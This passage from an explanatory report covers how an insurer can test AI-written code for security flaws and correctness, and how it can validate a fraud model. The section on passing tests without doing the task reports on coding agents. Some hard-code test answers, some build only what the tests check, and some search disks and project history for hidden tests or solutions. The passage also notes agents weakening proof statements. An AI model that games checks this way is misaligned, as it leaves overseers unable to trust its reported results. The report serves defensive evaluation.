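The assessor writes those rules as a grid, with a row for each kind of user and a column for each action. Six kinds of user (a visitor who has not logged in, the claimant, another customer, a handler, an investigator and an administrator) and 20 actions make 120 cases. For each case, the assessor tries the action as that user and compares the result with the grid. The test should send requests directly to the server, because hiding a button on the page does not stop anyone from sending the request behind it. A forbidden request that succeeds is a flaw. This test would find the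 page from the first section that shows a claim's documents to anyone who types in the claim number.

After the first round, a script can repeat the 120 cases whenever the code changes. The grid covers only written rules, so someone who handles claims should check it.

### How often AI-written code fails

The security company Veracode has the longest series of measurements. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment that doesn't mention security, and Veracode's static analyser checks the result. Veracode's July release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), reports an average pass rate of 56%. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate of the 11 new models, at 68%.

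In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average pass rate of 62% and called it the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) breaks the results down by type of flaw. Models passed 87.4% of the tasks on weak cryptography and 83.7% of those on SQL injection, almost the same as in July. The pass rate rose from 15% to 18% on cross-site scripting, in which untrusted text on a web page runs as a program in another person's browser. It stayed at about 12% on log injection, in which untrusted text reaches a log and can forge entries there.

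The gain is smaller than the headline figure because the two averages cover different sets of models. The July average covered more than 100 models tested since the programme began, while Vonk found that the October average covers the 18 models on the latest leaderboard. The October release gives the previous high as 68%, but the new high of 73% is only one point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. On 80 tasks, a score of 73% has a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 83%.

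Vonk also noticed that the October pass rates for the four kinds of flaw average only 50.4%, which is lower than the overall pass rate. The spring results had a similar gap even though the spring design gave each kind of flaw 20 tasks, so unequal numbers of tasks may not explain it. Until Veracode explains the gap, the insurer should rely more on the results for each kind of flaw than on the overall pass rate.

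Models do worse on tasks set in real projects. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a July study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report. Checkmarx, which sells code-security tools, paid for the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Kabanov ran four models on 200 tasks from two published benchmarks, one made of short snippets and the other of features to add to real projects. The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose.

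Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* instead describes the 24% to 36% as the secure share of the *working* code. That reading better fits Lagonsin's own statement that two-thirds to three-quarters of working answers had the flaw. If that reading is right, about 20% to 34% of all answers both worked and were secure.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, the project-based benchmark, which has 186 tasks from 100 projects. In the paper's own tests of older agents, 79.3% of working solutions were insecure.

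Studies of public code find far fewer flaws. Kraishan compared pull requests from five coding agents with those from people, using data from December 2024 to July 2025. Among the 8,933 requests that a program could check, 2.9% of the agents' and 4.6% of the people's contained a suspicious pattern. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical request was also several times larger than the other agents'. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe in which 12.1% of 7,703 public files attributed to AI tools had at least one detectable weakness.

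| Study | One case | How it checked for flaws | Result | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode, October | A function a model completed | Its own static analyser, four kinds of flaw | 62% passed | Veracode, which sells code scanners |
| Kabanov, as Lagonsin reports | A snippet, or a feature in a real project | A search for the one flaw each task targets | 24–36% working and secure | Checkmarx, which sells code-security tools |
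| Flood | An answer to one of 730 prompts | 72 automatic detectors | Average score of 58.9% | IOActive, which sells security testing |
| Bushell-Embling | A complete codebase | Secure Code Warrior's count of confirmed flaws | 15 flaws on average | Secure Code Warrior, which sells training |
| Kraishan | A pull request | Text patterns for eight kinds of flaw | 2.9% of agents' requests matched | A Texas Tech University researcher |

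These results are compatible because they measure different things. Veracode and Kabanov chose tasks in which it is easy to write insecure code, while most pull requests don't involve such a task. If 5% of changes did, and agents got 44% of those wrong, only 2.2% of all changes would contain a flaw, which is close to Kraishan's figure. Kraishan's patterns also miss flaws that depend on context, and can't confirm that an attacker could exploit the code they match. People also chose which jobs to give the agents.

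The software around a model also affects test results. Veracode's July tests used models without an agent's tools. In Flood's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% by itself and 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex app. However, Flood's report has inconsistencies, such as listing the vulnerable share of Python code as 43.4% in one place and 33.7% in another.

Companies that sell a remedy produced or funded four of the five studies in the table. Their figures may well be right, but an insurer needs its own flaw rate, from its own code and agents.

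### Insecure surroundings

Sun and colleagues, a university team, provide the best evidence on AI-written code added to an existing codebase, because they varied only the security of the surrounding code.

In their first experiment, Sun and colleagues had AI agents build 24 web applications in each of four programming frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks. The agents worked in folders that held secure applications, insecure applications or none, and they did not need any of these for the task. The researchers then tested whether each new application worked and ran simulated attacks on it. Across three agents, the share of applications that were both correct and secure was on average 3.4 percentage points lower when the folder held insecure applications than when it held none, and 4.4 points higher when it held secure ones.

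The second experiment used 20 pairs of C and C++ tasks. In each task, Sun and colleagues removed a piece of code where a memory flaw had once occurred and asked an agent to write it again. They then built the program and fed it an input known to trigger the original flaw. Insecure surrounding code lowered the share of secure solutions by 35.4 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 points across five agents and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose share fell from 91% to 42%.

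The gap is probably larger here because the agents had to read the surrounding code to do the task. But Sun and colleagues also picked places with very similar code nearby, so 35.4 points is the effect of having a bad example nearby. The average loss across a whole codebase is probably smaller.

Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the C and C++ gaps to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or giving them a general reminder about security, helped but still left gaps of 11 to 32 points. Agents mostly introduced the same kinds of flaw that the existing code had, so when the insurer finds a flaw, it should search for similar ones and fix them before assigning an agent to work on nearby code.

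Sun and colleagues also asked three agents to review C and C++ code in which they had just introduced a flaw. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. Asked separately to explain the code, they cited similar insecure code as the example they had followed in 76.5% of cases. But unprompted warnings were rare. Across all five agents, the final message mentioned the possible flaw in between 0% and 11.8% of cases. The 69.9% figure covers only flawed code, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

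### AI systems that find flaws

Current models can also find serious flaws that people and older tools missed. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 found high-severity vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, in well-tested projects that had been fuzzed for years. One of its methods was to look at past fixes and search for similar bugs that nobody had fixed. The account comes from the team that ran the tests and gives no false alarm rate. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, May 2026) rates GPT-5.5 level with Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability.

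Both the insurer and its attackers can use this ability. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* describes Claude Code Security, an Anthropic tool that scans a codebase and suggests fixes for a person to review. But someone has to check what such tools report. According to SRLabs' *ai verification bottleneck*, the project behind the widely used program curl stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 to reduce poor reports and the work of checking them.

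Models that can find security flaws still write insecure code because the two tasks are different. A model searching for flaws has a clear instruction, can try thousands of ideas, and needs only one to work. It can often confirm a flaw by making the program crash. A model writing a feature has to avoid every flaw at once, usually under instructions that mention only the feature. An insecure version passes the same functional tests as a secure one, so the model gets no sign that it has failed.

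In Blain and Noiseux's tests, older models recognised 70 of 89 flaws in their own code when asked to review it. In several of Kabanov's cases, a model described the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. According to Lagonsin, a general instruction to write securely added only 1 to 8 points on the project-based tasks. Requiring the model to list possible attacks before writing raised the share of code that both worked and was secure to between 43% and 49%, and a security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. The extra steps cost four to five times as much as writing the code alone, which is still cheap for login or payment code.

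Repairs need testing too. Surikov had four Claude models fix their own Python programs and gave them a second model's review and background information about each flaw. Static analysers then reported 42% fewer problems, or 57% fewer when the models also saw the analysers' first results, although some of that extra gain may come from fixing exactly what those analysers look for. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new kind of problem.

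### When to stop looking

An assessor can always search for longer, so the insurer needs a stopping rule. One method has two assessors test the same code separately and compare their lists. Suppose the first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second assessor found half of the first one's flaws, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. If its 15 are half, the total is 30. In general,

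estimated total = (first assessor's flaws × second assessor's flaws) / flaws in common.

Together the two assessors found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about five remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and a standard 95% interval goes as high as 11 remaining flaws.

The formula assumes that the assessors' misses are independent. If both overlook the same kinds of flaw, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Song's review experiment is a useful check because Song knew the true total was 150 errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 102. That would leave 17 errors unfound, when there were actually 65. The estimate can also be far too high if, for example, one assessor only fuzzes and the other only checks access control, because their lists will barely overlap.

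The error can be large enough to change whether the insurer should hire a third assessor. Suppose each undiscovered flaw costs the insurer £2,000, and a third assessor charges £6,000 and would find half of the remaining flaws. If five flaws remain, the third assessor saves £5,000 on average and isn't worth hiring. But if the first two assessors' misses have a correlation of 0.31, as in Song's pair, the same counts of 20, 15 and 10 imply about 44 flaws, with 19 still undiscovered. The third assessor would then save £19,000 on average. Unless the insurer has evidence that its assessors miss different flaws, it should plan for 19 remaining flaws rather than five.

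This calculation suits ordinary flaws. For code that controls payments or private records, the insurer should complete every step, fix every serious flaw, and keep bringing in new assessors until one finds no new serious flaw.

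## Testing whether AI-written code does its job

A claims service with no security flaws can still pay the wrong amounts. Ordinary tests should reveal this, but they are much weaker evidence if the coding agent wrote them or could read them while it worked. An agent usually keeps editing until the tests pass, and code can pass without doing what the insurer asked for. Researchers call this reward hacking, because many models receive a numerical reward for passing tests during training.

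### Passing the tests without doing the task

Sometimes the cause is a simple misreading. Suppose an agent applies the £5,000 limit to each item in a claim instead of to the whole claim. Its code and tests will contain the same mistake, so the tests will pass and the service will automatically pay a claim for three £4,000 items.

In other cases the agent builds only what the tests check. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that had to write a software library and could run the tests as they worked. The agents put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing.

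*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on 30 tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature by itself, but not the held-out tests, which checked the same features in combination. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the held-out ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks where it had more than 25,000. One agent was supposed to write a compiler that could translate any program into machine instructions, but instead wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

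Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong, because an agent that tried to build a working database but got the combinations wrong would produce the same gap. Either way, passing the visible tests is poor evidence that a large program works.

An agent can also search for an existing answer. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models three attempts at each of 20 tasks from three large open-source projects. Gui had removed all later versions from the projects' histories and blocked the network, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model looked for one anyway. They typically worked on the problem first and searched when they got stuck. Some looked for later versions of the project, then for deleted material in its storage, and finally searched the whole disk for a newer copy or the hidden tests.

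More models tended to make attempts on harder tasks. The only two tasks with no attempts were very simple, and one of them was to correct a malformed email address. The models also differed a lot. On the ten tasks from the FFmpeg and LLVM projects, MiniMax M3.1 Flash made attempts on nine and Kimi K2.7 on one. That task was to repair a build failure, and Gui accepts that searching the installed packages was a reasonable part of the job. Claude Opus 4.8 also searched them on that task and made no other attempts.

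These results don't show how often models cheat. Gui chose difficult tasks, did not test any GPT models, and recorded which kinds of search appeared in each set of three attempts but did not report the share of attempts that included a search. Some of the searches Gui counted, such as listing the installed libraries, can also be innocent.

Gui's sandbox contained nothing valuable, but on a developer's computer the same searches could reach passwords and other projects. The insurer should therefore keep held-out tests and finished solutions on a machine the agent can't reach, and log the agent's commands. Gui also cites audits in which telling agents exactly which sources were forbidden reduced the behaviour, while cutting off network access did not stop it.

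### Write the specification before the code

The first remedy is to have someone other than the agent write down what the code must do. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a document called a Verification Contract. It breaks each requirement into claims that a test could disprove, states the evidence needed for each claim, and lists open questions. A person approves it before any code exists, so the agent cannot adjust the claims to suit its program.

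For the £5,000 rule, the head of claims might approve these entries:

- **Guarantee:** the service never pays a claim totalling more than £5,000 without a handler's approval.
- **Guarantee:** if a customer raises an approved claim above £5,000, the service asks for approval again.
- **Evidence:** held-out tests of every route to payment, plus generated sequences of claims and amendments.
- **Open question:** do two £3,000 claims from the same storm count as one?

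The assessor then writes tests from this document before seeing the code, and adds more after reading the code. Sion and April tried this two-stage method on three small services. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service five times, and all 15 programs were correct. But when the researchers ran the model's own tests on versions with 46 planted faults, the tests caught only 85.1% of the faults on average. When the same model wrote tests in the two stages in a fresh session, its tests caught 95.4%.

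The fresh session did more work, and in its second stage it saw examples of broken code that its tests had missed. That explains some of its advantage, but tests from a separate run that never saw the code still caught 90.6%. The two-stage tests did no better than the agent's own on 35 of the 46 faults, and on one service there was no difference. GPT-5.5, tried as an assessor from another company, caught 85.1%, but a difference in skill may explain that result, as it may in Song's experiment.

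Writing tests from the specification also exposed gaps in it. The assessor raised at least one open question in 91.1% of these runs. These questions may be as useful to the insurer as the faults, because the agent would otherwise have guessed the answers.

### Hold back some of the tests

The agent needs some tests to work with, so the assessor gives it some and holds back the rest. The visible tests might check the £5,000 rule and the amendment page separately. A held-out test combines them by filing a claim for £4,000, waiting for approval, and then adding a £1,500 item. Such a test must not introduce a new requirement, or a correct program could fail it.

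When a held-out test fails, the assessor gives the developer the inputs, the result and the rule that the code broke, but not the test itself. The coding agent can then repair the fault without seeing how the assessor checks for it. Because the agent now has that example, the assessor also needs new examples to test the same rule.

The difference between the pass rates is worth recording. If the agent's code passes 98% of the visible tests and 80% of the held-out ones, the 18-point gap suggests that other untested combinations also fail. Sion and April found no gap on their three services, which were small and had precise specifications. The insurer's claims service is larger and probably has a vaguer specification.

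### Test general rules on generated claims

Most tests use examples that somebody thought of. In property-based testing, the assessor instead writes a rule that should always hold, and a tool generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. The claims service has several suitable rules:

- Sending the same claim twice never causes two payments.
- The total paid on a policy never exceeds its limit.
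- Uploading the same documents in a different order does not change the result.

When a rule fails, the tool usually shortens the input to the simplest case that still fails. A sequence of 40 actions might shrink to a customer pressing "submit", losing the connection and pressing "submit" again.

If the generator picks amounts evenly between 1p and £20,000, each claim has a one in two million chance of being for exactly £5,000, so even 10,000 claims have only a 0.5% chance of testing the limit itself. The assessor should set it to pick amounts at and around the limit much more often. The rules also need to be strict enough to fail a service that never pays anybody, since such a service would satisfy the first two.

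### Compare the new code with an older system

If the insurer is replacing a working system, it can run past claims through both versions, with payments switched off, and compare the results. This is especially useful when nobody wrote down how the old system behaves.

Suppose the assessor replays 20,000 claims and 300 come out differently. The assessor groups the differences by cause and finds that 240 come from a rule the insurer meant to change, 48 come from an error in the old system, and 12 are unexplained. Those 12 need an explanation before release. The comparison should include intermediate values as well as final payments, because the intermediate values would expose an error like the earlier mix-up of pounds and pence.

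Two systems can agree because they share an error, particularly if the agent copied its logic from the old code. Past claims also provide no evidence about a product the insurer has not sold before.

### Break the code on purpose

Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests catch faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. For example, it might change "more than £5,000" to "£5,000 or more". Tests at £4,999 and £5,001 would still pass and miss the fault, but a test at exactly £5,000 would catch it.

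If the tool makes 200 broken versions and the tests catch 150, the mutation score is

150 / 200 = 75%.

The assessor should then look at the other 50. Some may not be broken, because certain edits don't change what a program does. If ten are harmless, the score is 150/190, or about 79%. Among the remaining 40, a missed fault in the payment code matters far more than one in the layout of a help page, but both lower the score by the same amount.

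A mutation score of 75% does not mean that 75% of the code is correct, or that the tests would catch 75% of real bugs. Real bugs often involve several parts of a program, and a tool cannot break a feature that the agent forgot to write. The tests can score 100% even when the code is wrong. If the agent typed the wrong limit, £50,000, and wrote tests to match, those tests would catch every change to it. An agent that must raise its mutation score can do so by writing tests that require the code to keep behaving as it does now, even where that behaviour is wrong.

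Current agents write rather weak tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave six agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for complete sets of tests. It ran these tests on an average of 74 broken versions of each application, each violating one requirement. Claude Opus 5 did best, but its tests caught only 55.5% of the broken versions. GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, and the other four agents' caught less than 40%. The agents seemed to understand the specifications, since 96.1% of Claude's tests were correct and the programs it wrote from the same documents passed 91.8% of the reference tests. The tests often missed important combinations of inputs. For example, one agent tested a command with a single file when the command had to accept several.

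A large number of tests can also be misleading. According to *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), agents' tests covered more than human-written ones overall, but Claude Code typically wrote over seven times as many tests as people did. Some of the agents' tests still passed after the researchers emptied the function being tested. The assessor can run the same check in minutes.

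Tests must also accept correct code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), between 30% and 56% of the test suites that four models wrote from a specification accepted a correct human-written program. Claude's much higher figure of 96.1% counts individual tests, and one bad test is enough to make a whole suite reject correct code. If each test in a suite of 50 has an independent 98% chance of being right, there is only a 36% chance that all 50 are right.

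### Prove the most important rules

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. Someone writes a precise mathematical statement about the code. For the insurer, the statement might be that the routing function returns "handler" for every whole number of pence above 500,000. A person or an AI then writes a proof of the statement, and a program called a proof checker checks each step. The checker rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust an AI that wrote the proof.

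The checker doesn't test whether the statement is the right one. If the statement says 5,000,000 pence instead of 500,000, the proof can be valid, but for a limit of £50,000 instead of £5,000. The head of claims should therefore go through the statement with someone who can read the formal language. An agent that can't complete a proof may also weaken the statement or add a convenient assumption, so the assessor should compare the final statement with the approved one and list every assumption.

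Even a correct proof covers only what its statement describes. The insurer's proof would not show that every payment goes through the routing function, that the database stores amounts correctly or that £5,000 is a sensible limit. Its result would also depend on how it represents the computer, as with Blain and Noiseux's assumption of 32-bit arithmetic.

Proof used to be too expensive for most business software because specialists had to write it by hand. By late 2026, AI could do much of that work by trying a proof, reading the checker's errors and trying again. AI has helped less with deciding what to prove. According to Sion and April, turning a specification into things to verify without inventing requirements is an unsolved problem. They would replace testing with proof where a guarantee is critical and the code suits it. The insurer could reasonably try to prove its payment rule, but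 proving the whole claims service is probably not worth the effort.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, studied this using SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects that uses automated tests to check whether a fix works. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them.

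The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had merged, and they approved only about 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, compared with 34.9 points without it.

Maintainers rejected code for being verbose or ignoring the project's standards, for breaking something else, or for failing to fix the problem. An insurer could repair untidy code later, but code that breaks something else or doesn't fix the problem fails to do its job even though it passed its tests.

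The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and did not get a human developer's usual chance to respond to comments. METR says better instructions would probably resolve many of the complaints. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, but being told to ignore missing tests helped the agents.

Newer models do better, but still fall well short on harder tasks. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers list what they would require before merging a change. Code that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and other code loses points for lesser faults. One check runs the agent's tests on the unfixed program, where they should fail. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the 100 hardest tasks, at 34.3%.

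Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, released a harder version in October. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Grok 4.7 28.6%. These scores are not merge rates, because a solution can meet every essential requirement and still lose points. The share of solutions that met them all must therefore be at least as high as the score. The standard may also be stricter than real practice, since in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the code the project merged.

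Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) is closer to the insurer's situation because it uses private business code for jobs such as billing and tax. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%, but there were only ten tasks, so one unusual task could change that score by several points.

The results after merging are more encouraging. Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reversed 11.5% of those written by people, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for three other agents did not differ clearly from the rate for people. People chose which jobs to give these 2025 agents, and the code had already passed whatever review each project used. Still, the results suggest that a project with a working review process can accept AI-written code without undoing more of it than usual.

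### Decide whether to accept it

The assessor should report the evidence for each requirement separately. Sion and April advise against a single trust score, because nobody has an established way to combine a proof, a mutation score and a set of passed tests into one number. The insurer's report might include these entries:

| Requirement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above £5,000 without a handler's approval | Proof of the routing function, held-out tests of every route to payment, no harmful broken version missed | Verified |
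| No second payment for the same claim | 100,000 generated sequences, one failure after a lost connection | Violated |
| Same results as the old system, except for approved changes | 20,000 replayed claims, 12 unexplained differences | Partly verified |
| Normal service after a major storm | No test yet | Not verified |

The insurer should not release this version. It could pay a customer twice, and the 12 differences may have the same cause. Once the developers have fixed the fault, the assessor should rerun all the tests.

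A failed test should not block a release automatically, because the test itself may be wrong. In Sion and April's study, an automatic rule would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Most of these blocks came from a mistake in the researchers' test runner, which counted some tests it could not run as failures. The report should therefore have separate lists for tests that failed and tests that did not run. Even with the mistake corrected, the rule would have blocked a correct program in eight runs. The developer or the agent may dispute a failure, but the assessor should settle the dispute by checking the specification.

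The assessor signs the evidence, and the head of claims signs the decision to release, because the claims department will deal with any wrong payments. The developer who ran the agent should sign neither. For the most serious risks, the assessor should come from outside the software department, as in the earlier table of minimum assessors. If the head of claims accepts something that nobody has verified, such as performance after a storm, they should name it in the signed decision and give a date for testing it.

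The acceptance record should let another assessor repeat the work a year later. It needs:

- the exact versions of the code, the specification and the tests
- the name and version of the agent, its instructions, and which tests it could see
- who wrote the held-out tests, and whether they had seen the code
- every result, including disputed tests and broken versions that the tests missed
- the known faults and untested conditions that the insurer accepted, with the reasons
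- the signatures, the date, and the changes that would require a new decision

Any later change to the code cancels acceptance of the requirements it could affect. For example, if an agent edits the payment page, the requirements in the first two rows of the table need new evidence.

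## Validating a model before it is used

The fraud model, unlike the claims service, has no specification. Its assessor, whom banks call a validator, therefore judges it mainly by comparing its scores with how past claims turned out. Banks have validated models for years because they use them to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. The guidance US regulators wrote for banks suits an insurer fairly well.

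### The US banking guidance

In April 2026 three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models (SR 11-7) with a shorter document (SR 26-2). The regulators were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The fraud model fits that definition, but the £5,000 rule does not because it is a fixed rule that uses no such theory.

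SR 26-2 divides validation into three components. The validator assesses "conceptual soundness" by examining the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. "Outcomes analysis" compares the model's outputs with what happened. "Ongoing monitoring" checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

All of this depends on what the guidance calls effective challenge, which is critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. The experts need to understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing that others will act on their findings. A statistician who finds a serious fault in the fraud model but has no power to delay its launch does not provide effective challenge.

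The amount of validation work should match the model's materiality, meaning how much of the business depends on its output and what the output is for. The fraud model affects every claim, so it should get a full validation. For a model that forecasts how busy the staff canteen will be, the insurer could record that it exists and check occasionally that nobody has started using it for something important.

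SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover the language-model assistant even if the insurer were a large American bank.

### State the use and the cost of each error

The validator first asks the head of claims to write down what the fraud model is for. The model scores home and motor claims before payment, and an investigator examines any claim that scores above 0.7. It does not refuse claims or set premiums. If the pricing team later wants to use the scores to set premiums, that new use needs its own validation.

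The head of claims also puts a price on each kind of error. Suppose a missed fraud costs £1,500 on average, and a false alarm costs £60 in investigators' time and delay to an honest customer. With 10,000 claims a month, 200 of them fraudulent, the insurer can compare three cut-off scores:

| Cut-off | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Files opened | Missed frauds | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
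| 0.8 | 25% | 2% | 346 | £75,000 | £11,760 | £86,760 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 5% | 660 | £45,000 | £29,400 | £74,400 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 1,160 | £30,000 | £58,800 | £88,800 |

The 0.7 cut-off is cheapest if a false alarm costs about £60, but the 0.8 cut-off is cheaper once a false alarm costs more than £102. Someone who handles complaints should therefore check the £60 figure before anyone debates the model.

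### Examine the design and the data

Next the validator tries to rebuild the model from the developer's code and data. If the rebuilt model gives different scores, there is no point in going further until the developer can explain why.

The validator then asks what the model learned to predict. Its training data records which claims investigators confirmed as fraudulent, and investigators can confirm fraud only in the files they open. If they spent years concentrating on a few garages, the model may have learned which claims they tend to suspect, and may miss kinds of fraud they never looked for. Testing it on more claims labeled the same way would not reveal this.

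One remedy is to investigate a random sample of claims that the model did not flag. Suppose investigators open 300 of these and find no fraud. The simple interval formula from the first section fails here, because it would give a rate of 0% with no uncertainty at all. With no failures in n independent cases, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

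If a check of 300 unflagged files finds no fraud, the upper limit on the fraud rate among unflagged claims is about 1%. The model leaves 9,340 claims unflagged each month, so as many as 93 of them could be fraudulent, about three times the 30 expected from its measured miss rate. Even checking 900 files and finding no fraud would lower that limit only to about 31.

### Test on claims the developer never held

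The main test needs claims the developer has never had access to. If the developer's data ends in June, the claims department can hold back everything filed from July to December and give it only to the validator, after investigators have had time to finish their work. Later claims make a harder and more realistic test than a random sample of old ones, because the model will have to score future claims when it is in use.

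Accuracy, the share of claims a model gets right, is a poor measure when fraud is rare. A model that labeled every claim honest would be 98% accurate but catch no fraud, while the fraud model, at its 0.7 cut-off, would be 94.8% accurate and catch 170 frauds a month. The validator should therefore report the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately.

The validator might test the model on 200 fraudulent claims and 200 honest ones, so that there are enough frauds to count. If the model catches 170 of the frauds and clears 190 of the honest claims, it is right on 360 of the 400 claims, or 90%. The formula in the first section gives a 95% interval of about 3 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many claims.

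Comparing two models takes far more cases than most people expect. Suppose one model is truly right 90% of the time and another 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference (statisticians call this 80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.9 × 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.13] / (0.90 − 0.87)²,

which is about 1,770 cases. This assumes that each model gets different cases. If both models score the *same* claims, the validator can ignore those where both are right or both are wrong. Suppose only the better model is right on 6% of claims and only the weaker one on 3%. Then about 780 claims are enough, so the validator should nearly always give both models the same ones.

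All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. If the model misjudges a garage, it may get every claim from that garage wrong, so the validator learns less from four such claims than from four unrelated ones. Suppose the 400 claims come from 100 garages, four from each, and the results within a garage have a correlation of 0.3. The formula used earlier for the panel of AI judges applies here too, so each garage's four claims count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 2.1, independent claims. All 400 count as about 211, and the interval widens from 3 points either way to about 4. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a much larger effect on some popular language-model tests with groups of related questions, where the correct margin was over three times as wide as the simple formula gives.

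### Look for leaks from the test into training

Leakage occurs when a model benefits during testing from information it will not have in use. It is common even among professional researchers. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers.

The fraud model could have several kinds of leak:

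| Leak | Example at the insurer | How the validator looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| The same case in training and testing | A customer reopened a claim and it got a new number | Search for identical and nearly identical claims |
| Related cases in training and testing | One fraud ring filed claims in both | Keep each customer and garage entirely on one side, retrain, and see how far the score falls |
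| Information from the future | A field called "handler code" changes when a claim goes to the fraud team | Ask when each field gets its value, and test each field alone |
| Preparation that used the test data | The developer calculated each garage's fraud rate from all claims, including the test claims | Read the preparation code, and rerun it on the training claims only |
| Repeated use of the same test | The developer tried 50 versions and reported the best | Ask for a log of every test, and use new claims |

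The last kind involves no copied data, so developers often don't think of it as a leak. Suppose a developer tests 50 versions on the same 400 claims, and each version's true accuracy is 90%. If their errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 93% on average, purely by luck. Real versions resemble each other, so luck usually inflates the best score by less.

A field that predicts fraud almost perfectly by itself is more likely to be leaking the outcome than to be a real predictor. The best general check is to freeze the model and score claims that customers file afterwards. Those claims did not exist during training, so they can't have leaked into it. The validator still has to remove any field that staff fill in after the model would score the claim.

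### A hospital model that did worse outside its maker's tests

A case from medicine shows why buyers should run their own tests. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic, a hospital record software company, to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

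*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

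Part of the gap arose because Epic's developers and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis and its start time differently. The model also used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input, which is a problem similar to the "handler code" leak. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by repeating what they suspected.

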